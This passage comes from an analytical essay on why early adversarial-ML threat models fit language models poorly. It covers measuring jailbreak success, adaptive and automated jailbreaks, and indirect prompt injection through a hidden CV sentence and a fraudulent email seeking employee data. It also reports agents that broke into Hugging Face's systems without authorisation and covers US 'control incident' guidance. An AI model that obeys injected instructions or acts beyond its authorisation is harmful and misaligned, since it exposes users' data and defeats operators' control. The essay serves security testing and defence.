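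The last two rows need the most care. The search in question cost $14,200 and did not succeed, but a different search might succeed for less. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that meeting it does not make a model secure. FAR.AI used the same kinds of attack on every model, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show what an attacker could do after studying one model's defences. The UK AI Security Institute's experts work more like such an attacker, since they developed a new jailbreak when known ones were not enough.

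### Defences and adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger attacks can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to each defence. Early researchers predicted this, beginning with Barreno and colleagues, who in 2006 warned of an arms race.

Developers can also change their safeguards after a test, so a published time to break them may soon be out of date. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not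 verify how well the final version worked.

Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment also did not measure how soon an attacker would find another attack that worked. A tester could measure this for a language model by letting the experts start again after each update and recording how long they take to find the next jailbreak. If the times grow, the safeguards are improving, but if they stay near six hours, the developer has only removed individual jailbreaks.

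Automation may make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once an attacker has such a program, further attacks depend more on computing and access to the model than on an expert's time. A tester would then need to count queries again, as Lowd and Meek did.

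## Where the early threat models do not fit language models

A tester who counts queries or expert hours still has to define a successful attack and decide what the attacker may change and who the attacker is. The papers of 2004 to 2008 could settle these points in a few lines for spam filters and intrusion detectors. They assumed that every output is either right or wrong, that an input is only something to be judged, that each change to the input has some drawback for the attacker, and that the attacker is outside the system. Language models violate all four assumptions, though not in every use.

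### Outputs without a correct answer

In their 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues stated the first assumption, that the defender has some way to get the true label of each input, for example by having people sort the training set by hand. They considered only two classes, and wrote that extending their analysis of errors to more was "not straightforward". Lowd and Meek found with their Hotmail volunteers that people disagreed about what spam is, but a tester could treat such disagreements as a few errors among mostly correct labels.

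Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks against language models has no correct labels to check answers against. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early jailbreak studies searched the answers for certain phrases. Later ones mostly use a second language model to judge the answers, and many of these judges count every answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. People without specialist knowledge don't necessarily judge better, since they may be unable to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

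Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests. The model refuses 120 and answers 80, but 50 of the answers are too vague or too wrong to be useful. The attack's success rate is 40% if every answer counts and 15% if only useful ones do. SpamBayes's "unsure" label posed a similar problem, but a tester could resolve it by checking where the mail program puts unsure messages. The tester of a language model needs a chemist or a weapons expert to judge the answers, and two experts may disagree.

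A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose an undefended model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. The developer then adds a filter that works much like the judge and blocks the same 80. The other 20 still reach the user, but the measured number of successful attacks falls to zero. Rando and colleagues warn of this kind of overlap between judge and defence.

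Measuring how much a defence hurts ordinary users is no easier. For a spam filter, the tester counts the legitimate messages it blocks. A language model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. No fixed set of test questions can show how much less useful a milder defence makes the model, because people use these models for so many purposes.

One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than securing an image classifier, because a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that someone can split a harmful request into individually harmless questions, so it is hard to define what the model must never say.

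Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may be true of typical attacks but write that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. The UK AI Security Institute's timings suggest more progress, even against the worst attacks, which its experts were looking for. But the institute first had to define a successful answer, and it did so for a narrow field, biological misuse.

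### Inputs that give instructions

In the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues described a learning system as a function that maps points to classes, and assumed that the distance between any two points can be measured. In this model, an email with the words "ignore previous instructions" is treated as a point, like every other email. Naive Bayes adds the weights of the three words to the email's score.

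A program built on a language model treats the same words differently. The developer writes instructions, adds outside material such as an email or a web page, and sends everything to the model as a single text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate's data have acted as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the program, only writes something it will later read.

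David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate way of processing instructions. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can put markers around outside material and train the model to give that material less authority, which makes attacks harder. But the model processes the markers as text too, so they influence its predictions without enforcing the separation.

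Computer security had dealt with similar confusions for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web page field, such as one for a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by letting the developer fix the command's structure first, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison drew this parallel when he named prompt injection in 2022. The same fix isn't available for language models, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from content.

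The early attacks were crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), citing a 2023 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an attacker could add instructions to a Wikipedia article and AI agents that visited it would often follow them. (An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that let it act as well as write.) *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) cites 2022 work by Willison and by Perez and Ribeiro, and 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues, for the finding that crafted text can get past markers.

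Later attacks look more like fraud. In a 2025 example described by OpenAI, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It said the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI concludes that recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

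Neither developers nor official bodies now promise a complete solution to prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that the problem, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. David C also thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether to use a language model at all.

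*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible. It argues in part that a model which represents all text in the same way can't reliably recover where each piece came from, and that training covers finitely many examples while an attacker can word the same instruction in infinitely many ways. The claim applies only to models without an enforced separation between instructions and data. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

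The 2006 definitions do not cover an input that gives the classifier instructions. The closest early idea is the causative attack, but a poisoned filter still only assigns labels. Security researchers of the time did know that data could become instructions. Wagner and Soto, for example, assumed that an intruder had already taken control of a server program, and a common way to do that is a buffer overflow, in which data sent to a program overwrites part of what controls it. Researchers reasonably expected this to happen in the program that the detector monitored, because their detectors could not follow instructions.

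### Rewriting without a price per change

Lowd and Meek's cost function added up a spammer's changes feature by feature, but there is no agreed set of features for a request to a language model. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding the single word "not" reverses a request's meaning, and a good paraphrase may change every word without changing the meaning.

Attackers of language models also face different constraints from spammers, which is a deeper difficulty than choosing the features. A spammer loses sales if the disguise spoils the advertisement, because customers read the disguised version. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model cares only whether the answer is useful, not what the request looks like. The request can be a role-play, a string of gibberish or a very long text. It can also be a series of harmless questions, in which case there is no single original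 message from which to measure the changes.

Rando and colleagues explain why research on images could keep using a distance measure even though it was artificial. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed a limit on changes that kept the content the same. A harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the request was, so this reason for a limit does not apply.

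In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does have a document to preserve, but may be able to change it without doing any damage. A job candidate's CV, for example, must also impress a human reader, but text the reader can't see doesn't spoil it. Lowd and Meek's formula still applies, but it assigns a cost of zero to every hidden word, so it can't distinguish a good attack from a bad one. Spammers who used HTML to hide words had already exploited the same difference between what a program reads and what a person sees.

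Without a cost function, a tester also lacks a target for automatic search. Dalvi and colleagues could tell a computer exactly what to minimise. Researchers who attack language models have used substitutes, such as the probability that an answer begins with a phrase like "Sure, I can help you with that", but a model can begin that way and then write something useless. Rando and colleagues report that human experts therefore found better attacks than automated methods did. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automatic jailbreak generator, which suggests that the experts' advantage may not last.

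Measures such as expert hours and search budgets count the effort of finding an attack rather than its wording. For agents, a tester can also measure how often an attack works and how much damage a successful one can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the employee, so it uses a separate system to limit the refunds.

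A rough estimate of the loss is then

expected loss = attempts × success rate × largest loss per success

If 1,000 fraudulent messages succeed 1% of the time and the refund limit is $50, the company loses at most about $500. Halving the limit reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the success rate, and is much easier to guarantee, because an ordinary program can enforce the limit whatever the model does. The success rate is also uncertain, since the 50% for the restructuring email comes from one attack and one user request, and a cleverer email or a different request could change it. Lowd and Meek could compare each disguise with the true minimum, but nobody knows the highest success rate an email could achieve.

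Researchers could restore a simple cost function by restricting the attacker, for instance to adding a few words of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work because they make progress measurable, and reserve less well-defined ones for showing real dangers. Research on small changes to images shows the risk of favouring well-defined problems, since, as Gilmer and colleagues complained, researchers can spend years studying an attacker nobody has encountered.

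### When the tested system acts without permission

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acted together and without authorisation.

The game that Barreno and colleagues described has no move in which the trained model seeks out other computers, because the model is a classifier that only returns labels. A spam filter, for example, can lose important mail if it is badly trained, but it can't connect to another machine.

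US agencies have begun to treat such events as a separate category. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, defines a "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, and that compromise the limits the operator has set. The AI system is the source of the incident, while in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An event can be both if the agent breaks into another organisation's computers, but an unauthorised payment could be a control incident without any break-in.

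MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and another might cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

Lowd and Meek followed the usual procedure of attacking a filter and watching how it responded. To test an agent for control incidents, the tester instead gives it an ordinary task with clear limits and watches whether it stays within them. Lowd and Meek could attack their own copy of a filter without putting anyone at risk, but an agent that leaves its test environment may affect people uninvolved in the test. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently. They also recommend using AI systems to test the controls only where actions outside the agreed scope could not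 harm critical systems.

### Can wider definitions cover all four?

A defender of the early framework could reply that it was always meant to be adapted to each system. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their arguments "extend easily to arbitrary cost functions", and Huang and colleagues discussed how the application limits what an attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, likewise treats the harm and the means of causing it as dependent on the domain and the adversary. On this view, testers of language models only need to describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities more broadly.

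Prompt injection is a good test of this reply, which holds easily for the CV example. The candidate wants an interview, guesses that a language model will read the CV, and controls the text of the CV but not the recruiter's instructions. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this is a targeted exploratory integrity attack. The tester can even measure errors in the old way, by counting the unqualified candidates the program approves.

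The early threat models are harder to apply to an assistant that reads email. "Send the new employee's address to the compliance office" is a legitimate request if it comes from the user's manager and an attack if it comes from a stranger. The 2010 cost function requires a true label, but this message has none by itself, because whether the assistant should obey depends on who wrote it and on what the user wants. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* accordingly defines the attack by its source, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

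The framework can cover prompt injection if the input is defined to include the user's request and each writer's authority. However, the early results depended on simpler inputs. An attacker could compute the disguise that took the least effort because each word had a fixed weight, and the limits on how many queries an attack needed held because either the accepted or the blocked inputs formed a convex set. Nobody has shown that the enlarged inputs have any such structure. The broader definitions therefore give testers a useful checklist for prompt injection, but not a way to compute the best attack or prove how many attempts it needs.

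In one respect, the old definitions cover more than the new ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can mislead an agent even if it never follows outside instructions. For example, a website can display a false price to an agent that books the cheapest hotel. This is close to ordinary evasion, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not help because the page contains no instructions.

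The early threat models fit the unauthorised agent least well. A tester could treat the agent itself as the attacker, but its goals and abilities come from the defender's own training, so the tester can't simply state them in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA separate this problem from prompt injection by counting actions that result from prompt injection as "instructed", so those actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. An investigator who uses this definition has to find out whether the agent was following an instruction in something it read, which may be difficult after it has read thousands of pages.

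David C recommends a rule for prompt injection that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes material from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to employee records or to tools that send data elsewhere. This restriction holds however the email is worded, so a tester can check it without inventing attacks. But the stranger could still get the assistant to write a misleading summary.
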